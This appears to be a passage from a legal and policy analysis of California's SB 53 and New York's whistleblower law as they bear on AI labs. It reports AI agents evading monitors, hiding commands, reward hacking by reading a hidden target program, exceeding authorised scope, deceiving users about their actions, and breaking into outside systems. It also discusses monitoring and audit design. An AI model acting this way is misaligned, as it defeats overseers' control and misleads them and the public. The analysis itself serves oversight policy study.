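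| Report | To the Attorney General | To Cal OES | To a superior | To the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A covered employee reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Protected | Not protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Any employee reports a violation of SB 53 | Protected | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| An employee who is not covered reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

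It is unclear how many people the whistleblower sections cover. In those sections, critical safety incidents include the theft of model weights that leads only to a loss of property, whereas the company itself must report a theft only if it leads to death or injury. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophes. The institute thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but expects that a court may have to decide.

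In an interview for San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 53, defended limits on who qualifies for protection. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that companies wanted to keep their trade secrets safe. This is a fair concern about leaks to the public, but a weaker reason to exclude an engineer who goes to the Attorney General. Employees' reports under the new sections are exempt from public-records requests, and the Legislature could have extended that exemption to the engineer's report.

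The whistleblower sections of SB 53 define catastrophic risk more broadly than the rest of the law. They include risk from any foundation model, not just a frontier model, so a covered employee can report a danger from an agent that has not yet passed the computing threshold. The employer must still be a frontier developer. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. Companies need not publish their computing totals, so employees elsewhere may not be sure that the sections apply to them. Frontier developers must notify covered employees of their rights, either by a permanent workplace notice or in writing every year, which should reduce this uncertainty.

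### The anonymous channel inside the company

Large frontier developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it need not show a report to an officer or director accused in it. A report that an agent in training had defeated its monitors could therefore reach the board within three months without leaving the company.

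The statute does not define "reasonable", so a company could put its own lawyers in charge of the reporting channel. The Institute for Law & AI warns that employees may hesitate to confide in people whose duty is to the company. It adds that companies can probably identify who sent an anonymous report, particularly if few employees have access to the channel, and that the law does not expressly forbid them to try.

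An employee may use the channel with a good-faith belief that something is wrong, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If a new member of a safety team misreads a log and reports in good faith that an agent has escaped, she has used the channel properly. But she may have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and dismisses her.

SB 53 does not require companies to publish how they run these channels or how many reports they receive, so outsiders can't tell from the required documents whether employees trust the channels or whether a report has ever changed a training run.

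### If the company retaliates

Suppose a safety engineer reports a danger on 1 June and her employer dismisses her on 15 June, saying it is cutting her team. In court, she first has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. A message in which her manager complains about the report might be enough. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate and independent reason. A list of job cuts with her name on it would help the company if it dated from May, before her report, but probably not if it dated from 10 June.

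While the case continues, the engineer can ask for a temporary order, such as one that lets her return to work. The court must consider whether the company's treatment of her would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, California's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that qualifies as a large frontier developer. The institute expects an employee's own lawsuit, which could win damages, to be a stronger deterrent. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, is less confident, because the law does not provide for compensatory or punitive damages and she expects further litigation over what employees can recover.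 The new sections mention only injunctions and legal fees, but they leave remedies under other state laws intact.

### Three invented cases

A company is training an agent to find security flaws. The agent has learned to hide some of its commands from the monitoring software. It can reach part of the company's real network, and in tests it has broken into well-defended systems.

**A safety engineer tells the Attorney General.** Her job is to review alerts from the monitor, so she is a covered employee. The agent is evading its developer's control, and its skill and access to a real network make an attack that does a billion dollars in damage reasonably foreseeable. SB 53 should protect her, even if an investigation later finds the danger was smaller than she thought.

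The answer might change if the agent worked only on invented spreadsheets and could not hack. It could evade the monitor in the same way, but she would struggle to explain how this might kill more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. She would need evidence of a violation instead. If the hidden commands amounted to a critical safety incident, the company would have 15 days to report it, so on the third day its report would not yet be late.

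The law can protect an employee who reports a danger before anyone is hurt. A table in the San Francisco Public Press article lists such reports as unprotected, but the first ground for disclosure covers a danger, and the article's own text makes an exception for someone who predicts a catastrophe. Senator Wiener told the newspaper in November 2025 that he thought the law applied before or after harm, and the law's wording supports him. The newspaper is right that the bar is high. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, told it that an employee would need a crystal ball. This overstates the difficulty, since reasonable cause is much less than proof, but that may not reassure an engineer deciding whether to risk her job.

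**A reinforcement-learning engineer reports the same thing.** He writes the agent's scoring rules and has no duties concerning risk. He might argue that correcting a rule that rewards evasion counts as "addressing" risk, but if his job includes no such responsibility, he is not a covered employee. California law then protects him only if he reasonably believes the company has broken the law.

His protection therefore depends partly on what his employer has promised, and a vague framework makes it harder for many of the company's engineers to speak. If the framework says the company will stop any training run in which an agent defeats its monitors, and such a run is continuing, he can report a violation of SB 53. If the framework contains no commitment about training, he may have only the danger to report, and the law does not protect him for reporting that.

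The engineer who designs the rewards could tell the safety engineer, who could then go to the Attorney General. But his conversation with the safety engineer would not be protected if it concerned only a danger. This is odd, because he may be the first to understand why the agent is hiding its commands.

If an employee discloses the company's training environments, the rewards it uses and the share of computing that goes to agentic training, and nothing in the disclosure suggests a particular danger or a breach of the law, SB 53 does not protect the disclosure. This is true whether the employee works in safety or sales, and whether the information goes to a reporter or the Attorney General. The general law does not protect the disclosure either.

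Of the three disclosures, the recipe would add most to public knowledge of agentic training, since it would be grade 1 evidence with the details that outsiders usually lack. A whistleblower law could reasonably leave it out, because a company has a legitimate interest in keeping its methods from competitors. The recipe might still qualify as evidence of something else, such as a false statement. If the company had told the public that its agent was safe because it had never trained the agent to break into computers, and the list showed that it had, any employee could report the false statement to a government agency.

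### New York's older and broader law

Some confusion about the RAISE Act comes from its drafts. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (May 2025) described a section on employees' rights that lawmakers later removed. The section would have banned retaliation against employees who told their employer or the Attorney General about a substantial risk of critical harm. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, contains no protection for whistleblowers and provides only that the Act does not limit rights under existing law.

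The most relevant existing law is section 740 of New York's Labor Law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*), which applies to employers of every kind.

| Question | California's sections 1107 to 1107.2 | New York's section 740 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report? | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees and individual contractors, whatever their duties |
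| Which dangers count? | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| Who outside the company may receive the report? | The Attorney General and federal authorities | Legislatures, elected local bodies, courts, agencies and police |
| Must the employee tell the company first? | No | Usually, before going to a public body |
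| What must the company show to justify a dismissal? | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | That it acted on other grounds |

If the reinforcement-learning engineer worked in New York, section 740 would probably protect him. He would not need to work in safety, prove a violation, or predict 50 casualties. He would normally have to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. He could skip this step if the danger was imminent and serious, if he reasonably feared that the company would destroy evidence, or if he reasonably believed that his supervisor already knew and would do nothing.

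Section 740 also protects an employee who refuses to take part in a dangerous practice, so he could decline to continue the training run. SB 53's new sections do not include this protection. If the company retaliated, he would have two years to sue, and a court could reinstate him, award lost pay, and add punitive damages for wilful misconduct. If his claim had no basis, the court could order him to pay the company's legal fees.

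New York does not protect disclosures to the press or of a harmless training recipe either. Its broader law will do little to protect engineers employed in California, where many of the largest developers are based.

On 17 September 2026, without waiting for the RAISE Act to take effect, New York Attorney General Letitia James invited workers to report AI companies' unsafe activity through a confidential portal (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). She cited existing laws on data security and computer hacking as grounds for action, according to *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*, a law-firm note on Mondaq. An engineer could use the portal to report an agent that had broken into someone else's computers. The training that taught the agent to do so would be relevant, but none of the laws she cited requires a company to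 disclose it.

### What became known about GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke to the newspaper by name, so this was not simply a leak. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation that day, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters.

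Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that in tests the model sometimes continued without permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor about its own actions. But it was less likely to give up on hard tasks, and Mint describes a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it from taking unauthorised actions.

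Most of this is grade 3 evidence, because it concerns how a finished model behaved in tests. In its August report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found that its rewards for finishing tasks had side effects in another model. The conflict between persistence and restraint suggests that the same happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, but this is an inference.

Jain was more direct about what OpenAI would do next. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, she said the company would look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Since the correct behaviour includes asking before acting and reporting actions accurately, her description comes close to a grade 1 statement about agentic training. But it concerns training that OpenAI had not yet done, and it doesn't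 specify any tasks or environments.

Neither state's law appears to have produced these disclosures. Because OpenAI cancelled the release, it did not have to publish a transparency report under SB 53, and the RAISE Act was not yet in force. Jain was speaking for her employer and needed no protection from it. SB 53 would not have protected a colleague who gave the same test results to the newspaper without permission, however serious the results.

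### Resignations and public testimony

SB 53 gives little protection to an employee who resigns in protest and publishes the reasons, because the public is not among the law's listed recipients for disclosures. The law also does not specify whether former employees count as covered employees. New York's section 740 includes former employees, but only for reports to a supervisor or a public body.

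Former employees may also keep quiet to protect their equity. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, told a US Senate committee that September that departing staff stood to lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. The San Francisco Public Press points out that SB 53 does not mention this practice. A court might regard taking away someone's shares as retaliation if the person had reported to the Attorney General, but it would have less reason to do so under SB 53 if the person had spoken to a newspaper.

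New York gives testimony to lawmakers better protection. The New York City Council is an elected local body, so it counts as a public body under section 740. An employee who testified at a council hearing into her employer's practices would be protected if she reasonably believed they were illegal or dangerous, and she would not have to notify the company first. A hearing on AI in general might not count as an inquiry into her employer. In that case she could still disclose the danger to the council, but she would normally have to raise it with a supervisor first. Section 740 would not apply if she only explained how her company trains its agents, without identifying a danger or a violation.

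SB 53's list of recipients for disclosures by California employees does not include city councils. California's general whistleblower law protects testimony before a public body holding a hearing, but again only if the testimony concerns a violation. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that even members of Congress count as a "federal authority" under SB 53, so a covered employee who wanted to testify to Congress about a lawful but dangerous training run would do better to tell the Attorney General first.

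### The Attorney General's first report

Starting on 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the covered employees' reports that his office has reviewed. Employees' reports are confidential, so until then a lack of public cases is poor evidence that employees have stayed silent. An insider could have helped with the investigation behind the state's lawsuit against OpenAI without anyone outside knowing (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

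The yearly report goes to the Legislature and the Governor. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity or an employee's confidentiality, so it is very unlikely to include a training recipe. It also need only cover reports that covered employees make under the new sections. If the reinforcement-learning engineer reported a violation under the general law, the Attorney General could omit that report from the total. Complaints made only through a company's internal channel, or only to a federal authority, would not appear.

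The Attorney General could still include useful information about training, such as the number of reports about models under development. Even a sentence saying that three employees had reported agents evading their monitors during training would be grade 2 evidence, but it would not name the companies, and readers could not connect it with any particular model.

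## Proposed amendments and California's lawsuit, August to December 2026

On 21 August 2026, a month after admitting that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models still in training. In November the state sued OpenAI over the same breach, but under older laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices. By then, state investigators knew of many more incidents than OpenAI had made public, but apparently had few details.

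### OpenAI's proposal to monitor models in training

In a LinkedIn post, OpenAI's global affairs team called for developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for serious incidents (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The team defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also called for stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from bypassing their developer's own controls.

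*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to SB 53. The headline may overstate the reversal, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom warned about the cost of fragmented regulation but did not name SB 53, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026).

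By proposing the amendment, OpenAI comes close to admitting that SB 53 does not clearly require anyone to monitor a model while it trains. If training already counted as internal use, companies would have to cover it in their frameworks, and part of the amendment would be unnecessary. The request therefore fits the narrow reading, on which training is not internal use. It doesn't prove that reading correct, because companies sometimes ask legislators to state explicitly a duty that already exists.

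The definition of a serious incident would leave out much of what OpenAI itself reported in 2026.

| Episode | A serious incident under the proposal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face and download private code | Yes | They bypassed another company's controls and took confidential material |
| Agents gain administrator control of a shared service inside OpenAI | Perhaps | The controls were OpenAI's own, but similar conduct could threaten others |
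| An agent in training reaches a public chatbot on 20 September | Probably not | It got around OpenAI's network controls, and the chatbot was open to anyone |
| An agent in training reads the hidden program it was supposed to recreate, and earns a reward | Probably not | Everything happened inside the training environment |

The request for stronger cybersecurity could cover the middle two episodes. The last episode reveals the most about how rewards shape an agent but is the least likely to qualify.

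A company could also monitor every rollout without disclosing what it saw. On 9 September, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, proposed in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that a developer should promptly notify an organisation in writing if a model circumvents its security during development or evaluation and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to notify Hugging Face. But the notice would go to the victim and could omit the agent's tasks and rewards. Neither proposal would require a developer to publish any part of its training recipe.

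The monitoring duty might still produce evidence indirectly. To monitor a training run, a company has to record at least some of the agent's commands, what its tools returned, and the alerts that followed. An investigator could later demand those records, which would show the training environment in detail.

A duty to monitor is also weaker than a duty to intervene. In his post, Lehane said that OpenAI had expanded its monitoring during "tool-enabled training and evaluations". (He thereby volunteered that OpenAI trains models with tools, though he doesn't mention reinforcement learning there.) Eleven days later, on 20 September, a reviewer saw an alert, but OpenAI did not promptly stop the training run. OpenAI would arguably still have met a duty to monitor.

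By then OpenAI was already doing much of what it wanted the law to require. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its stricter standards for training and testing as "substantial engineering work". A law would require similar work from competitors that had not yet done it. That gives OpenAI a commercial reason to support the amendment, but OpenAI's motive is not a good argument against monitoring.

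### Wiener's criticism and the case for a narrow law

Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks the trouble began when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports his view that Newsom was wrong to choose the narrower law.

SB 1047 would have required developers to meet several duties before training, including being able to stop a training run, and this might have helped. But being able to stop a run doesn't ensure that staff will do so, and OpenAI's staff did not do so promptly in June or September. The bill's yearly outside audit might have exposed this problem earlier if the auditor had examined how staff responded to alerts.

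Legislators could also have caught the breach with a smaller change, by requiring reports of dangerous near misses without imposing SB 1047's duties before training. The late amendments in the California Assembly analysis had cut back such reporting requirements.

The best argument for a narrow law concerns the number of reports. Suppose a company runs a million rollouts in one round of agentic training, and in one of every 10,000 the agent gets past some restriction:

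1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 episodes

If a company found 100 episodes in a single round of training, most might be as minor as copying a corrected file. If it had to report each one within 15 days, Cal OES would receive 100 reports, and the serious one could easily get lost among them. A broad reporting duty could also punish careful companies, because a company that barely monitors its agents would find fewer episodes to report. OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this problem by requiring every developer to look for such episodes.

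These are good reasons to require reports only of serious episodes, but weaker reasons to exempt training, where an agent can also do serious damage. They hardly apply to a one-sentence statement that a developer used agentic training, which would take almost no time to write and create no backlog.

No bill making OpenAI's proposed changes is known to have become law by December 2026. OpenAI made the request only ten days before the Legislature's 2026 deadline for passing bills. In September, Lehane endorsed four other California bills that legislators had already passed. They concerned independent assessors, AI auditors, chatbots for children, and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. As he described them, none would require monitoring during training.

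### The grounds of the state's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). At a conference that month, he said his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court, but no court has ruled on his allegations.

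The suit has two legal grounds, public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law. A public nuisance is, roughly, something that endangers or obstructs a whole community, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end it. The Unfair Competition Law is meant to stop unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The state argues that OpenAI endangered the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed, and that it misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight.

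The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on nuisance, and not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a supporting role, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* mentions only those two grounds, as do the other reports of the suit.

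In September, the Midas Project said that OpenAI may have violated SB 53 when it released its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so.

The older laws may have suited the state better for the breach itself. Cal OES had already concluded that the breach was not reportable, so a claim that OpenAI failed to report it would have had to overcome that conclusion. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, lists an allegation that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. Under SB 53, the state would first have to show that this document was part of OpenAI's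 legally required framework, the same issue that complicated the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Under the older laws, the state can use any public statement about monitoring to show that OpenAI deceived the public, whichever document it appeared in.

The penalties are smaller, at up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The state would have to prove 200 violations against both defendants to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for one:

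$1,000,000 / (2 × $2,500) = 200

The total penalty is hard to predict because the court would decide what counts as a single violation. An injunction could matter more, because if the state wins, the court could order OpenAI to change how it isolates and supervises its agents, possibly including agents in training. SB 53 doesn't give any official the power to set such conditions in advance.

The complaint's one allegation about how OpenAI trains its models is that the company puts safeguards on its public models but "deliberately omits or removes these protections while experimenting with and training its models". OpenAI had already acknowledged turning off some safeguards for the July evaluation. If it confirmed that it also does so in training, that would be grade 2 evidence. Without that confirmation, the claim is only an opponent's accusation in court, and it doesn't identify the tasks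 or rewards.

Four non-profit groups prepared a broader suit, dated 12 November, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. They too relied on the Unfair Competition Law; only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. The groups allege in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that AI agents tried to hack a university library, submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police, and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. These allegations are also untested.

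### What the counts of 27 and 80 mean

As IBTimes UK reports, the complaint contrasts the 27 losses of control that OpenAI had made public with the more than 80 "during testing" that it allegedly admitted to investigators. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had published about a third of its cases:

27 / 80 ≈ 34%

More than 50 cases would then have been unknown to the public. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that the larger number also exceeds what outside researchers had found.

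Neither number measures severity. The Hugging Face breach, which involved hundreds of agents and about 17,600 recorded actions, counts as one incident, and so might an agent getting a single harmless message past a filter.

We can also learn very little about agentic training from the numbers. They don't show how often agents escape, because nobody has published the number of rollouts, and 80 cases in 10,000 rollouts would be far worse than 80 in a billion. They don't show that OpenAI is more careless than its competitors either, since a company with better monitoring will find more cases. It is even uncertain whether "during testing" includes training, although the state describes the 20 September training run as part of the same pattern.

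No public record attributes any of the 27 disclosures to a duty under SB 53, and NPR describes some of them as voluntary. Investigators appear to have obtained a total that the company had not published. This suggests that officials who can ask specific questions will learn things that SB 53's reporting rules and voluntary disclosures would not reveal.

The state alleges that OpenAI answered its investigative subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts", and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports the accusation that OpenAI withheld details of the full set of incidents it knew about. By the state's own account, it received a count of the incidents but not the records behind it. Headwaters Wire dates one subpoena to 30 September, less than seven weeks before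 the suit, so OpenAI might reply that it had too little time to produce everything.

If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal documents, which could include training logs. The logs would probably be the best evidence of agentic training that any official in either state has obtained. OpenAI could ask the court to keep them confidential, so the public might see only the parts quoted in a judgment or at trial.

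Investigations are a poor substitute for routine disclosure because someone has to suspect a problem first. Here, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it. If an agent defeats its monitors without leaving its developer's computers, there is no outside victim to report it.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had dealt constructively with the Attorney General. He also said, according to The Vanguard USA, that OpenAI had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

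Some of this is persuasive. OpenAI's August report was unusually frank about its own rewards, and Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their systems. If the state punishes the company that published most, others may decide to publish less. But competitors having the same problem doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, and a detailed report on one breach doesn't explain why dozens of other cases remained unpublished. There may be an innocent explanation, for example that most were trivial, but the public can't check it without a description of the cases.

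### Whether auditors would see training records

Independent auditors could examine training records before an accident happens. California's legislators cut yearly audits from SB 53 in 2025 but took up outside assessment again in 2026. According to Lehane, SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set rules for the registration, independence, transparency and accountability of AI auditors. Both bills were awaiting Newsom's decision when Lehane endorsed them on 9 September. Illinois's SB 315, which OpenAI also supported, provides for independent audits from 2028.

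As described, the California bills deal mainly with who may conduct audits. A qualified, independent auditor might still see only what the developer chooses to show. Lehane prefers federal rules, partly so that policymakers could set consistent standards for access to highly sensitive information.

The evidence an auditor needs depends on the purpose of the audit. Suppose a company's framework promises, "We monitor every training run in which a model uses tools, and we pause the run if we cannot rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes." To check this, an auditor needs a list of the runs, the time of each alert, and a record of what staff did next. An auditor who examined a run like the one on 20 September would find the long delay, and would probably also learn the agent's task, its tools and how the company rewarded it.

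If a company promised in its framework only to test each model before release, the auditor would not need to examine training logs. An audit requirement could therefore make companies even more reluctant to make promises about training, unless the law specified what the auditor must examine.

Access alone would not guarantee that an auditor finds the serious cases. In the invented round of a million rollouts, 100 contained an escape, or one in 10,000. If an auditor read 1,000 rollouts chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one escape would be:

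1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

To have a 90% chance, the auditor would have to read about 23,000. Starting with the company's alerts would be much quicker, but the audit would then miss whatever the company's monitoring had missed. A sensible auditor would do both, and might also plant a few fake escapes to see whether the monitoring detected them.

A published finding that a company had followed its framework would not show the public whether the company had used agentic training, even if the auditor had spent weeks reading rollouts. A law could fix this by requiring the auditor to confirm a short public statement about the training, which would keep the details of the method private.

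### Federal attempts to displace state laws

Congress could override the state laws, which would make much of this irrelevant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. By December 2026 no federal statute or court ruling was known to have displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and New York was still preparing to enforce its Act in January. The White House's September agreement with major AI companies is non-binding, as NPR notes, so it does not displace either law.

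OpenAI wants mandatory national rules but supports state laws until Congress passes them. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar safeguards and Congress eventually writes them into federal law. He wrote in September that several serious proposals were taking shape in Congress and urged it to act before it adjourned. His proposals for a federal law include common testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and ways to measure progress towards AI that improves itself, but not disclosure of training methods.

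If Congress copied SB 53's list of required disclosures and barred states from adding to it, developers across the country could stay silent about agentic training, and New York's DIGIT could no longer try to require a statement about it by rule. If Congress set only a minimum, California or New York could still ask for one.
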